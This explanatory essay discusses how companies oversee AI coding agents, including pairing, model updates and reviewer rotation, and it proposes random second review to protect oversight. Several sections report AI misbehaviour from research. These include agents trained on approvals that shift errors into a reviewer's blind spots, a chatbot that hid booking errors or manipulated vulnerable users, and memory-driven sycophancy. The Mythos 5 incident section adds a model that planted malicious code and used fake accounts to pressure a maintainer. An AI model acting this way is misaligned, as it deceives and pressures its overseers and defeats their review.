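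When an overseer loses skill, their oversight of every agent suffers. An engineer who can no longer write a refund routine unaided will probably be worse at checking anybody's refund code, including a new colleague's. Ending the engineer's pairing with one agent wouldn't fix that. The company would need to retest the engineer from time to time on work done without AI, whether it lets the agent act unsupervised only when paired with that engineer or under any qualified overseer.

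### Airline crews on their first day together

The best-known evidence in favour of familiarity comes from aviation. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers 37 major airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the NTSB had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. It reports how long the captain and first officer had been flying together, for the accidents where investigators knew.

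| | Accidents with data | First time together | Share | Estimate for ordinary flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day together | 15 | 11 | 73% | 6.8% and 30.3% (two airlines) |
| First flight together | 16 | 7 | 44% | 2.8% to 10.5% (four airlines) |

Fifteen accidents are enough to show that new crews were overrepresented, but far too few to show how much riskier a first day is. Even if 30.3% of ordinary flying days were a crew's first together, 11 or more of the 15 accidents would fall on first days by chance less than once in 1,000 times. An accident of this kind was an estimated 6 to 38 times as likely on a crew's first day as on a later one, depending on which of the two airlines is more typical. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to between about 2 and over 100 times.

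Other things could explain part of the difference. Investigators didn't know the crew's history in more than half of the 37 accidents, and the comparison figures come from a single month in 1993, after all the accidents had happened. New crews may also have differed in other ways. For example, in 53% of the accidents with data, the first officer was in their first year in that role at the airline. The NTSB also cites a 1986 NASA experiment that avoids some of these problems because every crew flew the same scenario in a simulator. Crews who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors than crews who hadn't.

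For an AI agent and its overseer, the more important limitation is the short time involved. The NTSB estimated the share of first days by dividing one by the average number of days a crew stayed together, so its figures of 6.8% and 30.3% correspond to about 15 days and 3 days. The comparison is between a crew's first day and the following days or weeks, and does not cover a captain and first officer who have flown together for a year. Pilots also talk to each other and can both adjust, and all of them had already qualified for the job.

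The accidents are therefore evidence for a short period of supervised work whenever a qualified engineer takes over an unfamiliar agent, but not for keeping the same engineer with the same agent indefinitely.

### How an update moves the errors

An overseer's knowledge of an agent is useful only while the agent keeps failing in the same places. Suppose the agent makes errors in 10% of its changes, 90% of those errors are in code that the senior engineer examines, and the engineer recognises 80% of the errors in that code. The engineer catches 72% of all errors, and 2.8% of changes contain uncaught errors. The vendor then releases a better model that makes errors in only 5% of changes, but only 30% of those errors are in code the engineer examines. If the engineer still recognises 80% of the errors there, the share caught falls to 24%, and uncaught errors rise to 3.8% of changes even though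 the agent makes half as many errors.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues demonstrated this effect in a game (*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, 2019). Online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. Workers who accepted all the advice would break even on average, so the only way to make money was to learn where the AI failed, for instance on blue squares.

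After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Teams performed better when the update only removed errors, so that the AI failed on, for example, small blue squares instead of all blue squares. When the update also introduced errors in new places, teams performed worse than those whose AI had not changed. Workers had to learn the new pattern of errors and lost money while they did.

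To measure how far an update preserves what users have learned, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

They then used more data to retrain simple models that predict outcomes such as whether a borrower will default or a hospital patient will die. The new models were better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 40% to 76%. Developers can raise the score by penalising new errors more heavily during training. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) notes that this generally makes the updated model less accurate.

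These models were far simpler than today's agents, and the researchers designed the game so that nobody could become good at the task itself. But an engineer can find an error by reading the code, without knowing the agent's habits, so the game probably exaggerates how much an overseer loses after an update. A company can still apply the same idea to its own agent by running the old and new versions on the same tasks.

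Suppose the old version gets 180 of 200 billing tasks right, and the new one gets 190 right but fails 8 of the original 180. The compatibility score is 172/180, or about 96%, but 8 of the new version's 10 failures are on tasks the old version got right, where a year of experience gives the engineer no particular reason to look. For an overseer, the share of remaining errors that are new is more informative than the compatibility score.

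*Update Opacity* (2026) points out that new software components, redesigned interfaces and changed oversight procedures, as well as retraining, can alter an AI system while its user's understanding stays fixed on an earlier version. The user's reasons for relying on the system can then stop being valid without the user noticing. Users did notice when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes complaints that their usual ways of prompting no longer worked as well. A new silent defect in billing code would be much harder to notice than a change in how a chatbot responds.

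People may not become more cautious on their own after a model update. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest Claude Code turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and Anthropic found that the increase was smooth across model releases. If users had become warier of each new model, these turns might have become shorter for a while after each release. The figure combines many users and tasks, so some users may still have become more cautious.

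A pair's record should therefore expire when the model changes. In the equation for catch rates in terms of overseer, agent and pair, an update can change how easy the agent's errors are to catch (aⱼ) and how well this overseer's knowledge fits them (gᵢⱼ), but it doesn't change the overseer's general ability (oᵢ). The senior engineer would keep the billing qualification, but last year's results with the agent would no longer justify letting the engineer run it overnight. The record should also expire after a major change to the agent's instructions or tools, and the company would need a version log to know when these changes happened.

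The company doesn't have to start from nothing when the grant lapses. It could first compare the two versions on past tasks, then plant errors of the new kinds and see whether the engineer catches them. If the new version fails in the same places and the engineer still catches the errors, the company could restore the grant within days.

A full test of every pair would be much harder to keep up to date. With the 200 seeded errors assumed earlier, testing one pair takes about eight weeks of full-time work. If the vendor changed the model every two months, the result would be out of date almost as soon as the test ended. The company could ask the vendor to keep the old version available for longer, but it would then miss the new version's improvements. Otherwise, the more often the agent changes, the more the company has to rely on what the overseer can do with any agent.

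## How an agent can learn what one reviewer will approve

While an engineer learns an agent's habits, the agent may also be adapting to the engineer. The log will show more approvals if the agent gets better at billing code, but also if its errors shift to the kinds this engineer overlooks.

### Selection without intent

An agent can adapt to a reviewer without intending to deceive. Suppose 10% of its changes are wrong, half because of refund errors and half because of date errors. The senior engineer catches 90% of the refund errors and 20% of the date errors, and never rejects correct work. A colleague has the opposite strengths. In each round, the developer retrains the agent to reproduce the work the engineer approved, so each kind of change becomes more or less common in proportion to how often the engineer approves it.

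| Share of all changes | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10% | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| Rejected by the senior engineer | 5.5% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Wrong, but approved by the senior engineer | 4.5% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| Rejected by the colleague, if asked | 5.5% | 3.9% | 3.1% |

Real training is messier, but this example shows what approval rewards. Rejections fell by 87% but uncaught errors fell by only 39%, so the agent has improved much less than it appears from the log. Nearly all the remaining errors are date errors. Training has created a harmful pair effect. The senior engineer reviews exactly as well as before but now catches 21% of the agent's errors, down from 55%, while the colleague would catch 89%.

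Retraining is one of three ways an agent can learn what one reviewer will approve. It requires a developer to collect people's verdicts and update the model with them. If the agent serves many people, it also needs a clue to who is reviewing, such as a name, a repository or a writing style, in order to treat one of them differently.

A tool can also store one user's decisions between sessions and apply them to later tasks, without changing the agent's underlying model. The coding tool in *Hedwig* does this. After each approval or denial, it updates a small statistical model that uses 13 features, including the size of the proposed action and the developer's earlier verdicts. The resulting score determines whether the agent goes ahead or checks in. On the same two small tasks, the agent checked in six times with a simulated cautious developer and four times with a simulated permissive one.

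In that test, the tool also recorded a preference for fewer check-ins if the simulated developer had approved at least 90% of actions. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of permission prompts overall, so the tool would probably record the same preference for many of them, whether or not they review carefully. The design provides some protection because approvals can't loosen the hard limits a developer sets, and the language model never sees the learned weights, so it can't easily tailor a change to avoid a check-in.

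The third route needs no storage beyond the current session. If, in the evening, the engineer accepts three changes without tests, the agent may infer that the fourth doesn't need any either. The effect should disappear when the session ends, but an overnight run can start with all the evening's decisions still in the agent's context.

### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on how training can teach an agent what a reviewer will approve. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process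 until the ratings stopped improving.

One of the four settings resembles the review of an agent's work. The chatbot tried to book something for the user, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to rate the chatbot lower when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip. An engineer who reads only the agent's summary of an overnight run also can't see the errors that the agent leaves out.

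In another setting, users described personal problems to a chatbot therapist. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings to replies that encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. The gameable users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the therapist, but the result held when the descriptions contained a different clue.

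Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They mixed ordinary safety training into each round, up to 75% of the data, but the harmful behaviour hardly declined. They also tried several versions of a filter, in which a stronger model removed harmful conversations from the training data. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

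Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot scored about the same on tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity as before training. The tests lack the clues that trigger the bad behaviour. Extra safety training even improved the scores of models that remained harmful. A company that tests its coding agent only with a generic reviewer could likewise miss bad behaviour that only certain reviewers trigger.

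The researchers also gave the trained chatbot a private space to reason before replying. It almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, though some of its reasoning also showed a willingness to manipulate. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this doesn't show whether the chatbot intended anything. But training that rewarded only ratings was enough to produce the behaviour.

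The models were small by current standards, although the effect also appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters. The larger weakness is that Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to give bad behaviour good ratings, and real people may be less likely to do so. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings. In one, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable reply in 24.9%. The gap was smaller in the other two collections, and often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. People's ratings do favour agreement, but much less strongly than the simulated users' ratings did.

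Williams and colleagues consider hired annotators a safer source of feedback than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will grade it. It can exploit weaknesses that most annotators share, but it can't tailor its behavior to one person's. This protection fails when annotators chat with the model, since the conversation gives it information about them. The researchers also expect the problem to get worse if developers train a separate version of a model for each user.

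An engineer who assigns tasks to an agent, corrects it and approves the result resembles a user much more than an anonymous annotator. A company that trained a separate copy of its agent on each engineer's approvals would create the arrangement that Williams and colleagues expect to be worst. Pooling everyone's approvals would dilute each engineer's influence, but the 2% result shows that dilution isn't enough if the model can tell reviewers apart. The model might also learn to recognise a type of reviewer, such as people who never open the test files. A new reviewer of that type would then have the same problem from the first day.

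### Memory and agreement in newer models

Researchers have since tested the routes that don't involve retraining, mostly by measuring sycophancy in chatbots. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

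Adding a memory profile, a summary of what the student had told the chatbot, raised the share of sycophantic replies by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding the conversations themselves raised it by 12, 2 and 4 points. Neither addition significantly changed GPT-5.1's share. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information about the user. If so, a vendor could remove much of the effect by rewriting the instruction.

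They also had two of the models explain political topics, and students rated how closely the explanations matched their own views. The match improved only when the model could accurately infer those views from the conversation. This supports the argument about annotators, since a model can't fit its answers to a person's opinions without some information about them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with 14 models and 3,298 messages from invented people. They measured the rate of inappropriate agreement, where a model fails to challenge a claim it should have corrected or qualified. A one-paragraph profile of the person raised the rate by 7.0 percentage points when it came directly before the message. A profile of somebody else made almost no difference, so the increase depended on the profile matching the person.

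All 14 models became more agreeable with a matching profile, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase was about the same for high-stakes claims (7.0 points) as for medium-stakes ones (6.9). Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately an average of 34% of the time with people who seemed unwilling to hear objections, compared with 14% for people who invited disagreement. An agent may therefore give fewer warnings to a senior engineer who is known to dislike being questioned, even if the agent has no memory.

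A conversation about the person raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, less than a profile did. The increase appeared even when the conversation was someone else's, so part of it was a general response to personal material. A long conversation about mathematics, science and code slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. When that conversation came between the profile and the message, the two together raised inappropriate agreement by 2.4 points. This is mildly reassuring for coding agents, whose sessions are mostly technical text.

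In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired stored memories with questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user's beliefs. The median model gave sycophantic answers on 97% of the 200 pairs. But the researchers built the set by searching for combinations that made models fail, so the result shows that memory can cause sycophancy in nearly every model they tested, not how often it does so in ordinary use. *OP-Bench* (2026) describes another kind of sycophancy, in which a model agrees that it remembers something it has no record of. In a code review, an engineer might wrongly say that the team had agreed to skip refund checks, and the agent might confirm it.

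None of these experiments measured whether a coding agent makes more of the errors that its regular reviewer misses. Agreeing with a mistaken claim is a related but different failure. If an engineer insists that partial refunds can't happen, a sycophantic agent might write code that doesn't handle them, without objecting, and the engineer would be unlikely to catch the omission. Most date errors don't start with a claim by the engineer, so evidence about sycophancy has little bearing on them.

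Records from real projects don't fill the gap. *Merged, Not Measured* found that repositories accepted a larger share of fixes from agents whose changes they had often merged before. Part of the reason could be that those agents had adapted to the maintainers. But in the repositories that accepted nearly all agents' changes, 97% of the merged fixes from one agent, Codex, had no third-party review, so the records can't show what the maintainers missed.

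### Pressure on a reviewer

An agent can also try to influence a reviewer it has never worked with. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

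According to AISI (2026), in the most serious case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. The test conditions were far more permissive than a company's should be. iTnews reports that Anthropic offers this model only by invitation (*Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*).

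The agent pressured a reviewer, and it didn't need months of approvals to learn how. Fake supporters could influence any maintainer, so replacing the maintainer wouldn't have solved the problem. The incident does show that an agent may treat a reviewer as an obstacle. A company should therefore prevent its agent from creating accounts or contacting reviewers outside the normal process, whoever oversees it.

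The later investigation also suggests that asking an agent whether it treats all reviewers alike, the simplest way to detect such behaviour, yields only weak evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. The model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. They found similar results in models from other companies.

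### People who know their audience

People also adjust to whoever will judge them. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, participants wrote down their thoughts on contested issues such as capital punishment. Those who expected to justify their views to a listener they knew to be liberal or conservative shifted towards that listener's position, while those who expected a listener whose views they didn't know considered more sides of the issue.

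Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that having to justify a judgement makes people more careful and self-critical only under certain conditions. People must know that they will have to justify their opinion before they start to form it, since those who have already committed to a position tend to defend it. They must also not know the audience's views, and the audience must be well informed and interested in both accuracy and how they reached their judgement.

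An AI agent doesn't care about its reputation the way these participants did, so the psychology may not carry over. But an agent that doesn't know who will review its work has no particular reviewer to adapt to. Williams and colleagues trust annotators more than users for the same reason. Assigning reviewers at random would make this kind of adaptation harder.

The research applies more directly to the people who check the regular reviewer. A newcomer who knows that the senior engineer approved a change, and expects to explain any objection to that engineer, has a reason to find it acceptable. A second reviewer should therefore not see the first reviewer's verdict, and should report to someone else.

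### Testing whether an agent fits its reviewer

The simplest test is to change only the reviewer's name. The company gives the agent the same tasks twice, once with the senior engineer named as reviewer and once with the colleague, and compares the work. It should compare the kinds of error as well as their number, since the agent could make the same number of errors for both people but of different kinds. It should also compare how often the agent writes tests, warns about a problem or asks for help.

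The test requires many tasks, but it takes little of anyone's time if the answers are already known. Suppose the agent makes errors in 5% of tasks for the senior engineer and 3% for the colleague. The company would need about 1,500 tasks under each name for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 10% and 5%, it would need about 430 under each name.

The agent may rely on a clue other than the name, so if the tool stores memories, the company should also swap the two engineers' memories while keeping the names fixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran this kind of test when they compared matching and mismatched profiles. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) used a similar swap with 48 people who had rated hazards in videos. A scheduler used each person's past ratings to choose three people for each video, and their judgements trained a model. By picking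 people likely to give high ratings, the scheduler raised the model's scores by 3.6 points out of 100, compared with choices that ignored past ratings. When the researchers gave the scheduler other people's histories, the scores were 4.8 points lower than with the right ones.

The raters judged honestly, yet their past verdicts still predicted their later ones well enough to change the result. An agent that could choose its own reviewer might use such verdicts to get more approvals without changing its work.

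Swapping names would not reveal the problem in the example with refund and date errors. That agent had learned from only one person's approvals, so it would make date errors whichever name appeared. To detect this, the company needs a second reviewer who regularly judges a random sample of the agent's changes without knowing the first reviewer's verdict.

Checking whether the two reviewers disagree more often over time is not enough, because in the example they disagree less. If they miss errors independently within each kind, they disagree on 7.4% of changes at the start and on 2.6% after two rounds of training, because the agent makes fewer errors overall. At the start, each reviewer is the only one to reject 37 out of 1,000 changes. After two rounds, the colleague alone rejects about 25 and the senior engineer alone rejects about 1. The company should therefore track how many changes each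 reviewer alone rejects, and have someone confirm that those changes really were wrong.

A senior engineer who had stopped paying attention would produce a similar imbalance. The company can use seeded errors to tell the two explanations apart if it keeps the mix of seeded errors fixed. An inattentive engineer will catch fewer seeded errors than before, while an engineer whose agent has adapted to them will catch as many but miss more of the agent's own errors. In the example, the engineer's miss rate on seeded errors stays at 45%, while their miss rate on the agent's errors rises from 45% to 79%. Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio, which divides the second rate by the first, rises from 1 to about 1.75.

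The company can test whether memory is the cause by clearing it and giving the agent a new batch of tasks. If the agent's errors return to their earlier mix, the company can keep the engineer and fix the tool. If they don't, it should suspect the training.

### Preferences worth learning

A company would want its agent to take users' preferences into account. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 17,500 comments from an AI code reviewer that developers had rejected. In 18.3% of them, the suggestion conflicted with the developer's personal coding preferences, and in another 23.7% it conflicted with a deliberate design choice. One developer had to remind the tool that they had already dealt with the point. A tool that remembered such decisions would save time without hiding any errors.

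A preference is legitimate if the engineer has the right to choose and other competent reviewers would accept the result. The agent can learn that this engineer likes short functions, wants database changes in a separate request or prefers to hear about design questions before it starts. It shouldn't stop writing date tests because it has learned that this engineer never runs them. It can write shorter summaries for a busy engineer, as long as it doesn't leave out the failures.

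The company could apply two checks to anything the agent has learned. First, it could ask the engineer whether they would still approve the work if they knew how the agent had adapted to them. An engineer would approve of the agent writing short functions because they prefer them, but probably not of it leaving out tests because they don't read them. Second, the company could show the work to a colleague who doesn't know whose preferences shaped it. The colleague may dislike the style but should still find the code correct.

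Current models don't always separate the two kinds of learning well. Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 cases in which using a stored memory was correct. GPT-5.2 gave sycophantic answers least often, but Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using the helpful memories, and results on the two tasks were only weakly related. Turning memory off would remove both the benefit and the harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding profiles when a task calls for correction or disagreement. A coding tool could follow this advice by using the engineer's preferences to write the code, then having a separate agent without access to those preferences check it against the billing rules.

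## Rotating reviewers and assigning them at random

*Rotation* means changing the person who reviews an agent, on a schedule or at random. If the agent's errors have become concentrated in areas its regular reviewer overlooks, a different reviewer should notice some of them. The value of rotation depends on how much the reviewers' weaknesses differ, because it doesn't make anyone a better reviewer.

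### Five reviewers with different blind spots

Suppose five engineers can review the billing agent. Each catches 60% of most errors but misses one type entirely, and each misses a different type. For the senior engineer, that type is date errors. If the senior engineer reviews every change, every date error gets through. If the company picks one of the five at random for each change, the probability that a date error gets through is

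(1/5 × 1) + (4/5 × 0.4) = 0.52

The first term covers the changes that go to the senior engineer, and the second covers those that go to someone else, who misses the error 40% of the time. The chance that reviewers catch at least one of five date errors is 1 − 0.52⁵, or about 96%. On average, about one date error gets through before a reviewer catches one. The company can then search older changes for more date errors and correct the agent.

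The gain comes entirely from the agent's drift toward the type of error the senior engineer misses. If the agent made equal numbers of all five types of error, the senior engineer would catch 48% of them (60% of four types and none of the fifth), the same as a randomly chosen reviewer.

Random assignment can also slow the drift if a developer retrains the agent on approved work. Retraining never makes date errors rarer if the senior engineer is the only reviewer, but with random reviewers, five rounds would cut the ratio of date errors to correct work to about 4% of its original value.

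Rotation doesn't help if all five engineers miss date errors, because those errors get through whoever reviews them. The benefit shrinks as more reviewers share the blind spot.

| Reviewers who always miss date errors | Chance that a date error gets through | Chance of catching at least one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 52% | 96% |
| 2 of 5 | 64% | 89% |
| 3 of 5 | 76% | 75% |
| 4 of 5 | 88% | 47% |
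| 5 of 5 | 100% | 0% |

Retraining on the whole team's approvals would leave only the errors that none of them catch. The agent could then fit the team as closely as it once fitted the senior engineer. Before relying on rotation, the company should therefore seed errors of each type and check that at least one of the five engineers catches each type. If nobody catches date errors, the company needs a new reviewer who does or an automatic date test.

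A fixed schedule gives weaker protection than random assignment. If each engineer reviews for a month at a time, all the date errors in the senior engineer's month get through. An agent with memory also has a month to adapt to each person. It is safer to pick the reviewer at random, and only after the agent finishes each change.

### Random auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on assigning inspectors at random comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. The factories used to choose and pay these auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator for two years to change how auditors were chosen and paid at about half of 473 plants, selected at random.

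The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, in visits that they didn't announce. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the back-checks earned more.

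Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit, whatever the plant emitted. For airborne particles, they reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit, but back-checks at the same group of plants found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reform reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

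About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reformed system than in the comparison group. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raised the estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

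The results can't be attributed to random assignment alone, because every plant in the reformed group got all the reforms together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each reform separately, and they argue that the reforms depend on one another. A plant could still secretly pay a randomly assigned auditor if there were no back-checks, and an auditor known for leniency would still attract business if plants chose their own auditors.

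Some evidence suggests that the other parts of the reform mattered. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. This comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that the bonus had an effect. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time and reported more honestly in the reformed group, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors replacing worse ones.

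Gujarat's old rules already barred any audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but false reports were common under those rules. Limiting tenure does little if the plant can also choose the next auditor.

### New audit partners and returning factory auditors

Company audits also provide evidence on rotation, in a setting where corruption is less open. A senior accountant called the engagement partner leads each audit, and many countries require a new one after some years. Supporters of the rule argue that a new partner takes a fresh look and has no friendship with the client's managers to protect, while critics object that the new partner doesn't know the client.

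*Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, by Lennox, Wu and Zhang, examines audit adjustments in China, which are corrections that auditors make to a client's accounts before publication. It finds that audits were better in the years just before and after a mandatory change of partner. A fresh look could explain the improvement after the change. Supporters of rotation also expect a "peer review effect" before it, in which a partner works more carefully because a successor will soon see the files. An engineer who knew that a colleague would take over supervising the agent in a month might also work more carefully.

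Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, found the opposite in the United States. Financial reporting was worse in a new partner's first two years than in the old partner's last two, especially for larger clients. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) describes another American study that found some evidence of a decline under new partners, perhaps because they knew less about the client.

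The largest American study of audit partner rotation, Gipper, Hail and Leuz's *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, found little effect on audit quality either way. It used confidential data from the US audit regulator to check whether quality changed over a partner's term, using measures such as later corrections to the accounts, fraud scores and the regulator's inspection findings. Their working paper, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), covers 17,903 yearly audits of 3,333 companies by six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014, with 3,852 changes of partner.

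Nearly all of these measures stayed flat from the first year of a partner's tenure to the fifth. The exception was announcements that earlier accounts had been wrong. About 6% of companies made one in a given year, and that share fell by about half a percentage point with each year of tenure. New partners may have been finding their predecessors' mistakes, which would be a small benefit of a fresh look.

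These studies may disagree for several reasons. Litt and colleagues couldn't see when partners changed, so they assumed that each served a full five years. Gipper and colleagues found that 38% of changes came earlier, so the assumption must have put some audits under the wrong partner. Statistical controls also matter. With only basic controls, Gipper and colleagues found that quality seemed to improve slightly with tenure, but the pattern disappeared when they accounted for audit risk and more features of the client's business. The Chinese study used a different measure of quality in a different legal system. Strict inspections and the threat of lawsuits may keep American partners careful whether or not they are new.

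Rotating partners may have caused a real loss of knowledge that audit firms made up for with extra work, which could explain the flat result. Firms spent about 2% more hours on an audit in a partner's first year than in the third, and at large clients the incoming partner seems to have shadowed the outgoing one before the handover. US rules also remove a partner after five years, so the data can't show whether quality would have fallen in the eighth or tenth year.

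Evidence from factories is less favourable to using reviewers who already know the site. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one company between 2004 and 2009. They found that auditors reported fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before. They compared different audits of the same factory, and adjusted for how many audits it had already had and who paid for them.

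Teams with more experience or training reported more violations, while teams that already knew a factory reported fewer. If overseers of AI agents behaved the same way, that would be a reason to base an agent's permission to act unsupervised on its overseer's qualifications rather than on how long the two have worked together.

Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors concentrate on problems they already know about, or grow too friendly with managers. But nobody repeated the inspections, so the researchers couldn't count the violations that auditors missed. A factory may also have learned what a particular auditor looks for and fixed those things first, which would make it safer in those respects but perhaps not in others.

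### Why an agent isn't a client

Gujarat's auditors wanted the factories' business, and factory inspectors can befriend managers. An AI agent doesn't hire its reviewer or socialize with them. Most of the 80% fall in false reports probably came from removing the auditors' reason to lie, whereas an engineer who approves a faulty change has usually just missed the fault. Paying that engineer differently won't help them recognize date errors, though it might make them look for longer.

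The engineer who gave the agent a task may resemble the polluting plant more closely, because the engineer wants the change merged and may know which colleague approves things quickly. If engineers can choose who reviews their agents' work, lenient reviewers will get more of it. Random assignment would prevent this even if the agent had never adapted to anybody.

The explanation based on attention is the part of the factory evidence that best applies to AI agents. A reviewer who has found refund errors for a year may keep looking for them, even if no friendship is involved. The audit studies can't show how large this effect would be with an agent, or how soon it would appear, because audit partners see a client's accounts once a year, while an engineer may review hundreds of an agent's changes in a week.

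Factory owners also respond to an honest audit because they fear a fine. An agent doesn't, so catching its errors improves it only if the company uses them to change its training, instructions or tools.

### What rotation costs

With constant rotation, the company loses the benefit of whatever the regular overseer has learned about the agent. Suppose familiarity raises the senior engineer's catch rate from 60% to 70% outside the blind spot. Let q be the share of the agent's errors that are date errors, and suppose the rest are of types that all five engineers can catch. The senior engineer then catches 0.70(1 − q) of all errors, while a random reviewer catches 0.60(1 − q) + 0.48q. The company catches more errors by keeping the senior engineer if q is below about 17%, and by choosing reviewers at random if q is higher.

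Reviewers also apply different standards. Short and colleagues had to leave several categories out of their analysis, such as dormitory conditions, because auditors applied them only at some factories or interpreted them differently from country to country. They also cite research in which new government inspectors reported every violation because they lacked the confidence to judge which ones were serious. A rise in rejections after a change of reviewer may therefore include many false alarms.

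The agent would also seem to get better and worse in the approval log as lenient and strict reviewers took turns. The company can reduce this problem by writing a standard for each class of action and recording the reviewer's name beside each verdict.

The third drawback is diluted responsibility. When five people each review a fifth of the work, nobody may feel answerable for the agent as a whole or notice that the same odd error has come up in three different queues. Having two people review everything can also dilute responsibility. If each catches 60% of errors and they miss errors independently, they catch 84% together. But if each relies on the other and slips to 40%, they catch 64% together, hardly more than the 60% one careful reviewer would catch alone.

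In American audits, a lead partner runs the audit and a review partner checks it. In Gipper and colleagues' data, the median lead partner spent 293 hours on an audit and the median review partner 51. Both have to leave after five years, but not necessarily at the same time, so one can still know the client when the other is new.

### A stable overseer and a random second review

A company can follow the same principle with an agent. One main overseer learns how the agent tends to behave and is responsible for its work, and other qualified engineers review a random sample of that work a second time.

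1. The main overseer reviews the agent's changes as usual and records a verdict on each.
2. A random draw then selects a share of all the changes, including those the overseer rejected. Neither the overseer nor the agent knows in advance which ones.
3. A second draw assigns each selected change to another qualified engineer, who judges it by the same written standard without seeing the first verdict.
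4. When the two disagree, a third person works out whether the change was wrong.

Gujarat's back-checks are a good model for the details. The auditors knew the chance of a back-check was 20% but not when one would happen, and half the back-checks took place within ten days of the audit. The engineers who did them came from institutions that never audited those plants.

Somebody also has to act on the results. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a companion report, describes a separate test in which government inspectors visited some plants about four times a year instead of twice. In the preliminary results, the inspectors cited more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers think this was because any penalty was still several steps away. For the billing agent, repeated misses could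 lead to a new test for the overseer, or to the loss of the overnight permission until somebody has corrected the agent.

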